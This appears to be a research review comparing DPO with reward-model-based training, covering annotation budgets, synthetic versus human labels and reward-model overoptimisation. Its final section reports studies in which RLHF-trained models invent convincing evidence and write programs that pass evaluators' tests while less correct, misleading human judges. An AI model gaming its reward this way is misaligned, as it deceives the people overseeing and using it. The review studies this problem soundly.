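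The reward model was still useful after offline DPO. A round of online DPO, using new summaries from the offline DPO model, helped more than a second pass over the human comparisons. It also improved a measure that doesn't use GPT-4o and instead combines how well the generator fits the comparisons with how far it has moved from the reference model.

The equivalence theorems predict no gap between networks this similar, so at least one of their assumptions must fail here. This is good evidence for (d) on this task. The advantage is much larger than the 0.7 points Ivison and colleagues found, but the two numbers measure different things. A small improvement in every summary can change many head-to-head verdicts while barely changing the share of mathematics or coding problems a model solves.

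### Five rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap before proposing their own.

One explanation is that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded. The objection to this is theoretical rather than experimental. By the argument from information theory, a reward model's labels add no information to the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues also prove that on-policy samples add nothing in a version of SPIN, a related method that trains a generator to prefer demonstrations to its own outputs. The average update in that version is identical to that of plain SFT.

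But samples that add no information can still help a training run make better use of the information it has. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the shuffled pairs gave worse results than the ordered ones, even though they contained the same outputs and labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why on-policy DPO might gain, based on how well the samples cover the good outputs. It mainly requires each batch to be larger than a threshold that depends on this coverage. The analysis assumes that training collects new preference data after every update, so it doesn't directly apply when a reward model supplies the labels.

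Another explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the generator close to the reference model, as in the example with outputs A, B and C. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it is the whole cause, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and some methods without a reference model also do well. They add that both arms of their experiment used the same regulariser. That point is weaker than it looks, because DPO's regulariser acts only on the outputs in its training pairs, so the same formula restrains a generator more effectively when the pairs are its own samples.

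Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem because redundant samples make a good generator quicker to find. To test this, Swamy and colleagues generated and labelled more on-policy summaries for the prompts in the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the number of training pairs. The win rate barely improved, but the first batch of samples may already have provided most of the benefit.

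The next possibility is that reward models learn better than generators from varied data, since the human comparisons covered summaries from many models. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the better one. Adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO still improved the win rate, so varied data can't be the only cause.

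Their other result from this dataset is harder to reconcile with their view. When online DPO started from the SFT model, it only roughly matched offline DPO. They say this is unsurprising because online DPO was just relabelling the same kind of samples, but it would also be expected if the original gap came from training on other models' summaries. The round that helped used samples from the offline DPO model, which were new to training. Both results therefore fit the idea that on-policy samples matter.

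The last explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs. Swamy and colleagues compared three kinds of reward model trained from the same checkpoint: an explicit one, DPO's implicit one, and an implicit one without a reference model. The explicit model was best at predicting held-out human comparisons, and DPO's implicit model was worst. The order was the same when each model picked the best of many new summaries. Since the explicit model was already ahead on familiar data, better generalisation can't be the root cause.

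Choosing among the DPO generator's own summaries by DPO's implicit reward still improved the win rate in this test, so the generator could to some extent recognise better summaries than it usually wrote. Tang and colleagues had found that none of their generators could rank its own samples significantly better than chance. Their models were smaller and were trained with a different loss, so it isn't clear what explains the difference.

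### A simple verifier narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues propose that two-stage training works better because the reward is simpler than the generator. Suppose people's preferences between summaries depend mainly on accuracy, coverage and brevity. Many generators fit 92,900 comparisons about equally well, including some that behave oddly on new posts, but far fewer of them are optimal for a simple reward. If training a reward model tends to find simple rewards, optimising against it leads to a generator in this smaller group, whereas DPO has to search among all the generators that fit.

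If the reward model must come from a set of simple rewards, two-stage training provably finds the generator that best fits the comparisons among those that are optimal for a reward in the set. The proof assumes that the generator can represent the ideal solution exactly. In principle, a developer could get the same result by restricting DPO to the same group of generators, but the only known practical way to do so is to fit a reward model first.

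Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model to check that judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the generator chose among its summaries nearly as well as reward models of the generator's size, and larger ones were not noticeably better. This may be specific to short summaries. Ivison and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 16 outputs on a wider set of tasks, and the gain over the SFT model rose from 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model to 10.3 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

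The steady gap of 10 to 12 points is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The gap should close with enough comparisons, but Swamy and colleagues suggest that the available dataset is far too small for that to happen, and that the reward model may become more complicated as it sees more comparisons. If so, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any trend over a realistic range of dataset sizes.

Two more specific predictions are that two-stage training should lose its advantage when outputs are very short and when the reward is as complicated as the best generator. The test of the first prediction shortened the summaries to two words, which left the generator almost nothing to plan. A round of online DPO on top of offline DPO added only about one point to the win rate. The test of the second prediction used ROUGE-L with hidden reference summaries as the reward. Online DPO brought no improvement,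 although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

### What else the two tests changed

Both results match the predictions, but each test also differed from the main experiment in other ways:

| | Main experiment | Two-word summaries | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the better output | People | GPT-4o | A formula |
| Where the pairs came from | Many different models | GPT-4o | The SFT model |
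| Maximum length | 53 tokens | 5 tokens | 53 tokens |
| Final measure | GPT-4o's verdict on 600 posts | GPT-4o's verdict on 6,000 posts | ROUGE-L score |

The narrower dataset from the earlier test combined GPT-4o labels with pairs from the SFT model, and an online round on top of offline DPO still helped. So the lack of human labels probably doesn't explain the result for two-word summaries, and using the SFT model's own outputs probably doesn't explain the result for ROUGE-L.

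Two-word summaries of the same post can differ in only a few ways, so offline DPO may already have come close to the best achievable win rate. If so, any further method would gain little, regardless of whether judging is easier than producing. The one-point figure is also not directly comparable with the 10 to 12 points in the main experiment. It measures what online DPO adds after offline DPO, whereas the larger figure compares the two methods when both start from the SFT model.

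With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to guess the hidden reference, so its rankings are probably poor. A poor reward model would remove the advantage of two-stage training under almost any explanation of that advantage. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives an example from a different setting, in which online DPO did substantially worse with labels from a weak language model with half a billion parameters than with labels from a dedicated reward model of the same size. The weak model's labels worked well in offline training, though. The paper suggests that such a labeller would need continual updating as the generator's outputs change.

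A cleaner test would compare a simple reward with a complicated one that a reward model can still learn accurately, keeping the length, the labeller and the source of the pairs fixed. ROUGE-L isn't suitable as the complicated reward, because its complexity comes from hiding the information needed to compute it.

### Judging well without producing well

Swamy and colleagues also used their hypothesis to explain why implicit reward models are less accurate than explicit ones. They argued that an implicit reward model has to learn something more complex from the same comparisons because it is also a generator. Razin and colleagues challenge this argument with their experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, in which an implicit reward model judged cycles as well as an explicit one without learning to produce them.

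Razin and colleagues blame the reliance on particular tokens instead. To demonstrate this, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer responses that agreed with a series of statements over responses that disagreed, using only four wordings of each. Both kinds learned these preferences perfectly. When the responses were reworded, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Accuracy that far below chance means that raising the reward of one wording had lowered the reward of others with the same meaning.

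They found a more moderate version of this in realistic data. The table gives the average accuracy of reward models built from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat comparisons, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
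| Mathematics | New comparisons from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from a dataset with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models trained on chat were about ten points ahead on mathematics and code. If they were weaker because they had to learn a harder task, they should have trailed there too. Razin and colleagues also found that neither the reference model nor the use of every token's representation explained the difference in accuracy.

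This removes one piece of support for the simple-verifier hypothesis, since the lower accuracy of implicit reward models no longer shows that generators are harder to learn. It doesn't refute the main claim, that optimising against a simple reward leads to a better generator than DPO does. Razin and colleagues say that gaps between generating and verifying may still explain why generators trained in the two ways differ. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment doesn't test this, because it included no two-stage training. Reinforcement learning might also have failed there, since the reward model can't reward valid cycles if the generator never writes one.

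But the reliance on particular tokens could also explain the main gap. DPO's generator is the same network as the implicit reward model, so if training makes it favour certain wordings instead of certain meanings, its summaries may suffer too. The ROUGE-L test can't separate the two explanations, because the explicit reward model's advantage should disappear under either one. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so capturing meaning better would help little.

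The two-word summaries could in principle separate the two explanations. Swamy and colleagues expect an explicit reward model to have no advantage when an output is a single token, because the generator then has nothing to plan. Razin and colleagues prove that it can still have one if training leaves the network's internal representations fixed. Under that condition, an implicit reward model does no better than chance on one-token outputs that it never saw in training, while an explicit one can rank them correctly. The very small gain in the two-word test therefore fits the simple-verifier hypothesis somewhat better, but it isn't decisive, because most of the words in the test summaries may have appeared in the training pairs.

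### Two sample counts on different scales

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report how many comparisons it takes to train a generator with DPO and how many to train a reward model. Their system has 30 open language models answer each prompt, then picks two of the answers for a language model to label in place of people. The best selection methods look for pairs where one answer is likely to be much better than the other. The researchers then trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on the labelled pairs with DPO and another as a reward model.

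DPO produced a better generator with 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs than with 60,000 randomly chosen ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to match one trained on the full dataset. Taken at face value, these results mean that learning to judge required four to eight times as many comparisons as learning to produce, the opposite of claim (c).

However, the two figures cannot be compared point for point. Melikidze and colleagues scored the generators on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat, and the reward models on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a reward model ranks outputs.

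The reward model also had a harder target to reach. With the full set of prompts, random pairs improved the generator's average score by 4.6 points, while one of the best selection methods improved it by 12.7. DPO therefore needed only about a third of its eventual gain to beat random selection. For the reward model, random pairs gave a gain of 27.8 points and the same selection method 31.2, so it needed about nine tenths of its eventual gain to match random selection. Even if both had learned at the same rate, the reward model would have needed more pairs to reach its target.

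DPO's gain may also have had little to do with learning from judgements. One selection method required no judge. It paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. This gave the largest DPO gain in the main comparison, 13.7 points, but the smallest gain for the reward model, 10.0 points. A generator can improve a great deal by becoming more like a stronger model, even if it doesn't learn which of two good answers people would prefer. Melikidze and colleagues did not train a generator against their reward models, so their results don't show whether a generator learns more from the same pairs directly or through a reward model.

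## Experiments that fix the annotation bill

A developer with $1,000 to spend on labels can buy demonstrations, comparisons or some of each, from people or a language model. Experiments that give every method the same comparisons don't show which of these to buy. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied the choice between demonstrations and comparisons with more than 1,000 training runs.

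Their four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 labels, and each demonstration or comparison counted as one label. The researchers split each budget between demonstrations and comparisons in five ways, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the labels. They then trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using SFT on the demonstrations followed by DPO on the comparisons.

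Below 1,000 labels, using only demonstrations worked best. As budgets grew, the best mixtures had a larger share of comparisons. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 labels with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75%. This fits the idea that demonstrations help most while a generator still gets the length and format wrong. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

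### Why a few demonstrations are needed

When none of the budget went to demonstrations, applying DPO directly to a small pretrained model improved it little or not at all on any task. Larger models eventually learned to summarise and follow instructions from comparisons alone, but they made only modest progress in mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised performance on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

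In one test problem, a pair of heels costs $33, a second pair costs twice as much, and the two pairs together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots. Asked for the price of the boots, the pretrained Llama 3.1 model answered "$200" with no working. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it wrote numbered steps but got stuck repeating the same meaningless sum. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, it added up the heels correctly but subtracted the five dollars. Only the model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons reached the right answer, $104.

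Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the problem to DPO's reference model, a pretrained model that usually answers in a word or two and so is far from one that reasons in steps. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model helped slightly. A little SFT gives DPO a reference model that already writes in the right format.

Doing without demonstrations may be a bigger disadvantage than these results suggest. The mathematics comparisons used solutions from a Llama model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, which they did not count towards the labelling budget. A team with no demonstrations would have to compare the pretrained model's answers, many of which contain no reasoning.

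### When a demonstration costs more

Counting labels treats demonstrations and comparisons as equally expensive. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce the mathematics data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human labels, they cite published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. Those prices are closer together than the times needed to write and judge novel passages would suggest.

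The researchers therefore recalculated their results for a range of relative prices, from a demonstration costing as much as ten comparisons to a comparison costing as much as five demonstrations. If a demonstration costs one cent and a comparison a tenth of a cent, for example, ten dollars pays for 1,000 demonstrations, or for 100 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons. At most of these prices, it was better to spend the money on comparisons after some initial SFT. Buying mainly demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

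The helpfulness task is a poor test of what it costs to write demonstrations, because its demonstrations were selected by judging, as the highest-rated responses in existing datasets. Having annotators write their own answers would cost a different amount, and those answers might be more or less useful.

### How much the exact split matters

A developer who can't run hundreds of trials needs to know how much a wrong guess about the split would hurt performance. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for the range of splits that score at least 90% as well as the best. They used the same four tasks and five splits, with budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 labels for the main analysis. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the range covered 55% to 75% of all possible splits on most tasks. It was generally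 wider for larger models and when demonstrations cost more relative to comparisons.

The range also carried over from small models to large ones. Wang and colleagues suggest trying the five splits on the smallest model in a family and using the middle of its range for the larger model. The chosen split came within 5% of the larger model's best score in 94.3% of cases. In three settings that also tested an even split, the small model's splits met this 5% standard 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 20% to 60% for the even split. Searching with a 1-billion-parameter model took about 100 minutes on one GPU and cost about $2, roughly the same as a single run with the 8-billion-parameter model.

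The split can matter even when the range is wide, because a 10% tolerance is generous. If the best split solves 80% of problems, one that solves 72% still counts as near-optimal. The range can also be wide because training achieves little. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 for helpfulness before training and about 2.3 afterwards. Since 90% of 2.3 is 2.07, even a split that barely improved the model would nearly qualify.

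The range widens with model size partly because of the same definition. A larger model usually has a higher best score, so a margin of 10% of that score is also larger. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed margin based on the smallest model's score, the widening largely persisted for Qwen models. For Llama models in mathematics, the range instead narrowed to a single split at 8 billion parameters.

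### Labels and computing

Human labels cost far more than training on them. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of SFT or DPO at $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example. By these figures, training on 10,000 examples costs at most $3, while 10,000 human labels at $0.50 each cost $5,000. Synthetic labels at $0.001 each would cost only $10, so the computing cost would no longer be negligible. When the researchers budgeted GPU time instead of labels, the range of near-optimal splits in mathematics shrank to a single split for the smallest model, because DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT.

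These estimates don't cover two-stage training. Stiennon and colleagues needed 320 GPU-days, which would cost $9,600 at the $1.25 per GPU-hour that Wang and colleagues assume, although the hardware was different.

### Human comparisons against synthetic ones

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic labels at equal cost. They priced a human comparison at $1.30. A synthetic one, for which language models wrote the prompt and both responses and chose the better response, cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. The same money therefore paid for very different amounts of data:

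| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO on the pairs. A language model judged how often each trained model's output was better than a reference response.

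Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Adding more helped little and sometimes did harm. For example, the Olmo model's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

Human data did no better than synthetic data at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for helpfulness in the Llama and Qwen models, but not in Olmo. For summarisation, it remained worse at every budget. Training on small amounts of human data made the Qwen model worse at summarising. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and reached 52% only with 10,000.

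The $13,000 figure depends heavily on the assumed price of $1.30 per comparison. Banerjee and colleagues derived that price from the crowdworker bill for another dataset and checked prices between $1.00 and $1.60. Liu and colleagues give a much lower estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair, and the comparisons that Wu, Hu and colleagues collected cost about $0.28 each. At $0.30 each, 10,000 human comparisons would cost $3,000. Synthetic data would still do better at low budgets, since it gets close to its best results for a few hundred dollars.

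It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the labels, because the prompts and responses differed too. A model that had already learned to follow instructions wrote the synthetic responses, so SFT on them lets a pretrained model copy a more capable one, regardless of who chose between the responses. Melikidze and colleagues got their largest DPO gain similarly, by always preferring a large model's answer to a small model's. The price of the synthetic data also excludes the cost of any human labels used to train the models that wrote and judged the responses.

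Human datasets vary in quality as well. One of those tested infers preferences from Reddit votes, which can reward a joke or an early comment as much as a helpful answer. Training on a filtered version still left all three models worse than before. Buying more labels doesn't necessarily make up for poor ones. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to a reward model's initial training data, its performance hardly changed.

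Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of $13,000 on human comparisons and the rest on synthetic ones. The mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone. On summarisation, the Llama model won 52% to 56% of the time with a mixture, 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Synthetic labels are so cheap that even 1% of the budget bought about 6,700 of them for summarisation, against 9,900 human ones. These experiments therefore don't show what adding a small number of synthetic labels would do.

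### When an AI judges AI labels

A language model that evaluates the results may share biases with the one that supplied the labels. If both favour a certain tone, for example, training on the labeller's choices will improve the evaluator's verdicts even if people see no improvement. Banerjee and colleagues reduced this risk by using models from different companies, Qwen-3-32B to label and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to evaluate.

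Two of the researchers also judged 50 of the evaluation comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the evaluator agreed with one researcher 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, the evaluator agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. With only 50 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about six or seven points. More importantly, overall agreement doesn't show which side the disagreements favour. An evaluator could agree with people 75% of the time and still favour models trained on synthetic data in most of the remaining cases.

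Banerjee and colleagues point out that these models wrote shorter outputs than models trained on human data did, so a preference for long answers can't explain their success. This argument is reasonable for helpfulness. On summarisation, however, the evaluator had instructions to prefer a shorter, well-formatted summary to one that repeated itself or was longer than the post, even if the shorter one covered less. This may have favoured the shorter outputs.

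Raghavendra and colleagues list a similar concern about GPT-4o, which they used both to produce data and to evaluate outputs, though the overlap between these uses was limited. They used GPT-4o to produce the mathematics data but scored mathematics by the final answer. They also used it to judge the summaries and helpful responses, but the training data for those tasks came from existing datasets.

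Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran a more direct test with human judges. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against a reward model, using either crowdworkers' comparisons or GPT-4's. The judges preferred the outputs of the version trained with human labels to those of an older OpenAI model 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the version trained with GPT-4's labels and 44% for the starting model. The five-point advantage for human labels is about twice its standard error, but the test matched the labels by type of task, not by cost, and simulated labels can be around 50 times cheaper.

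The ranking of two models also depended on the judge. People gave a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations a higher win rate than one trained on 52,000 (44.3% versus 40.7%), while simulated judges favoured the model trained on 52,000 (39.2% versus 36.7%). The simulated judges otherwise ranked the methods much as people did, so they are useful for finding large differences but less reliable for close ones.

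### Reward models trained on paid labels

None of the three budget studies from 2025 and 2026 trained a reward model on the labels it bought. Raghavendra and colleagues chose DPO partly to avoid having to train one, and Banerjee and colleagues also used DPO. Wang and colleagues ran some experiments with reinforcement learning, but took the rewards from the same measures they later used for grading. They rewarded correct answers in mathematics and used the ROUGE-L score as the reward in summarisation. For helpfulness, a ready-made reward model supplied both the rewards and the final scores. These results can't show whether purchased comparisons are more useful for training a reward model or for DPO.

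Older work comes closer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had the same annotators compare machine summaries of Reddit posts and write their own. People preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time, so the annotators' summaries were much better demonstrations than the ones Stiennon and colleagues had used. Wu, Hu and colleagues compared a model trained entirely on written answers with one trained on fewer written answers plus marked errors. The table shows what each route used, including in the experiment by Dubois and colleagues. The hours are the average time per label multiplied by the number of labels.

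| Study | Labels for the reward-model route | Labels for SFT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | 5,000 comparisons (85 hours) | 5,000 written summaries (272 hours) |
| Wu, Hu and colleagues | 1,000 written answers and feedback on about 2,850 others (535 hours) | 3,853 written answers (963 hours) |
| Dubois and colleagues | 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 human comparisons ($3,000 for the comparisons) | 52,000 demonstrations |

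Human judges preferred the reward-model approach in all three studies, though by very different margins. In the first two, it also took much less annotation time, so extra labour can't explain the result. Each study has its own weakness as a test of reward models.

Scheurer and colleagues used their reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries, and the chosen summaries beat those from SFT with 100, 1,000 or 5,000 labels of each kind. But the 64 summaries came from a version of GPT-3 already trained to follow instructions, while SFT had to start from plain GPT-3 because OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune the instruction-following version. Even without a reward model, the instruction-following version was better than plain GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 labels.

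With 5,000 labels, the choice of starting model explains less of the result. The instruction-following model alone beat the human-written summaries 22.5% of the time, and the SFT model did so 28.9% of the time. Using the reward model to choose among 64 summaries raised the instruction-following model above the SFT model, so the reward model must have added at least six percentage points. This is good evidence that comparisons can be a better use of annotators' time than demonstrations. However, the SFT model wrote only one summary for each post instead of 64.

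The same study tested written criticism as a third kind of label. An annotator described the main fault in a machine summary, a language model revised the summary, and the revisions served as SFT data for a generator. Writing the criticism took nearly as long as writing a summary, and the generator's win rate of 31.3% was only slightly higher than that of SFT on human summaries. Using the reward model to choose among 64 of this generator's summaries raised the win rate to 50.8%. Collecting both the criticism and the comparison took about four minutes a post, while a written summary took three and a quarter.

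The evidence from Wu, Hu and colleagues is weaker. On 200 test questions, people found the answers from the reward-model route more complete 22% of the time and less complete 17% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found fewer factual errors in these answers. But this route used marked errors, which may be more useful than ordinary comparisons. A reward model trained on comparisons, which took the same time to collect, predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time. By an automatic measure, the generator trained with it was slightly more factual than the SFT model but wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text.

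In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, reinforcement learning against the reward model achieved a win rate of 55.1%, compared with 50.7% for choosing the best of 1,024 outputs. Part of the gain may come from length, since outputs became much longer and annotators tended to favour longer ones. Adding 42,000 demonstrations to the original 10,000 didn't help. SFT on the outputs people preferred, a crude form of direct training on the same comparisons, lowered the win rate to 37.9%.

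DPO is a stronger competitor, but Dubois and colleagues tested it only with simulated annotators and judges. DPO and reinforcement learning both scored 46.8% in that test, against 36.7% for the model they started from. Training on the comparisons therefore added about ten points, and using them to train a separate reward model brought no further gain.

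## What happens when training pushes against the verifier

A reward model is worth the labels used to train it only if the outputs it scores highest are high quality. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both select for high scores, so the outputs they favour aren't typical. Overoptimisation begins when the score keeps rising but independently measured quality starts to fall. Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics verifier reached that point at about 400 attempts per problem.

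### If the errors are only noise

Suppose that scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and that both are measured in standard deviations from the average output. An output with score $s$ then has an expected quality of $\rho s$. If $a_n$ is the expected value of the highest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, best-of-n improves quality by

$$\rho \, a_n$$

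With 16 outputs, $a_{16}$ is about 1.77, so a perfect verifier gains about 1.77 standard deviations. A verifier with $\rho = 0.6$ gains 1.06, about as much as a perfect verifier would gain from four outputs. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since it means ranking a random pair correctly about 70% of the time.

In this model, optimizing harder against the verifier never lowers quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs gains 1.94 with the imperfect verifier and 3.24 with the perfect one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same rule for a score that equals quality plus independent normal noise. Choosing the highest score partly selects for favourable noise, so quality still improves, but by less than the score suggests. They point out that this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality.

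### Large errors in rare outputs

The normal model is too optimistic because a verifier's worst errors may occur on rare outputs. Suppose one output in a thousand has a flaw that always gets it the top score, although the output's quality is one standard deviation below average. For all other outputs, the correlation between score and quality is still 0.6.

| Outputs ($n$) | Chance that a flawed one is among them | Average gain in quality |
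|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.08 |

Testing the verifier on random pairs would hardly reveal the flaw, because only about one pair in 500 contains such an output. Two reward models with the same test accuracy can therefore withstand very different amounts of optimisation. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because a generator that has learned to produce outputs that trigger the flaw can produce them every time.

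Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. The researchers think failures on unfamiliar outputs like these cause most of the decline they measured.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring that decline with human judges would take a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it, always marking the higher-scoring output as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a generator against each small model and graded the generator's outputs with the gold model.

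The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. To describe the curves, they measured the distance $d$ that optimisation had moved the generator, defined as the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gold scores fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

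with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. A larger $\beta$ means that the reward model's errors do more damage as $d$ grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 outputs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

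Larger reward models reached higher peak gold scores. A larger generator gained less because it started from a higher score, but it peaked at nearly the same distance. The KL penalty acted only like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

One riddle in the experiment was to name something that is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which the small reward model scored higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single question can therefore differ greatly from the average curve.

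The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, and the small reward models may share its errors. The experiment leaves out mistakes in the labels, such as a preference for answers that only look right.

### What more comparisons buy

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised the peak gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

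At two minutes each, 2,000 comparisons take an annotator 67 hours, and ten hours yields only 300. Those 300 would have been nearly useless for training these reward models. This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that demonstrations are a better use of the budget than comparisons below 1,000 labels, although they used DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with up to 8,192 outputs, closely followed

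$$a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

By this formula, going from 3,000 to 30,000 comparisons raises the peak slightly more than going from 30,000 to 300,000. At two minutes per comparison, the first step takes 900 hours of labelling and the second takes 9,000. The formula also fitted well when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. Since the formula fits from 600 comparisons upwards, the threshold of 2,000 may be specific to the older models.

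Their theory also suggests how hard to optimise. If $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality and $p$ the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, the improvement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 10,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$, the second term in the braces is 5.3. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at roughly 550 outputs, and sampling more can't raise the bound. Doubling the comparisons about doubles that number of outputs.

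The bound applies to any use of the comparisons, including DPO, but it assumes that the qualities of different outputs are independent, so comparisons provide no information about outputs outside the dataset. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new outputs. In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, and some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts.

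### When people are misled

If a generator only exploits a reward model's mistakes, people may still notice that its outputs are bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training can also make errors harder for people to spot. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

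| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs people accepted | All judgements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests as the reward | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. The acceptance figures cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase in acceptance. In the first row, people ended up choosing between two answers less accurately than chance.

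After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3%. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

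The reward for programs correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded outputs that were actually correct, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

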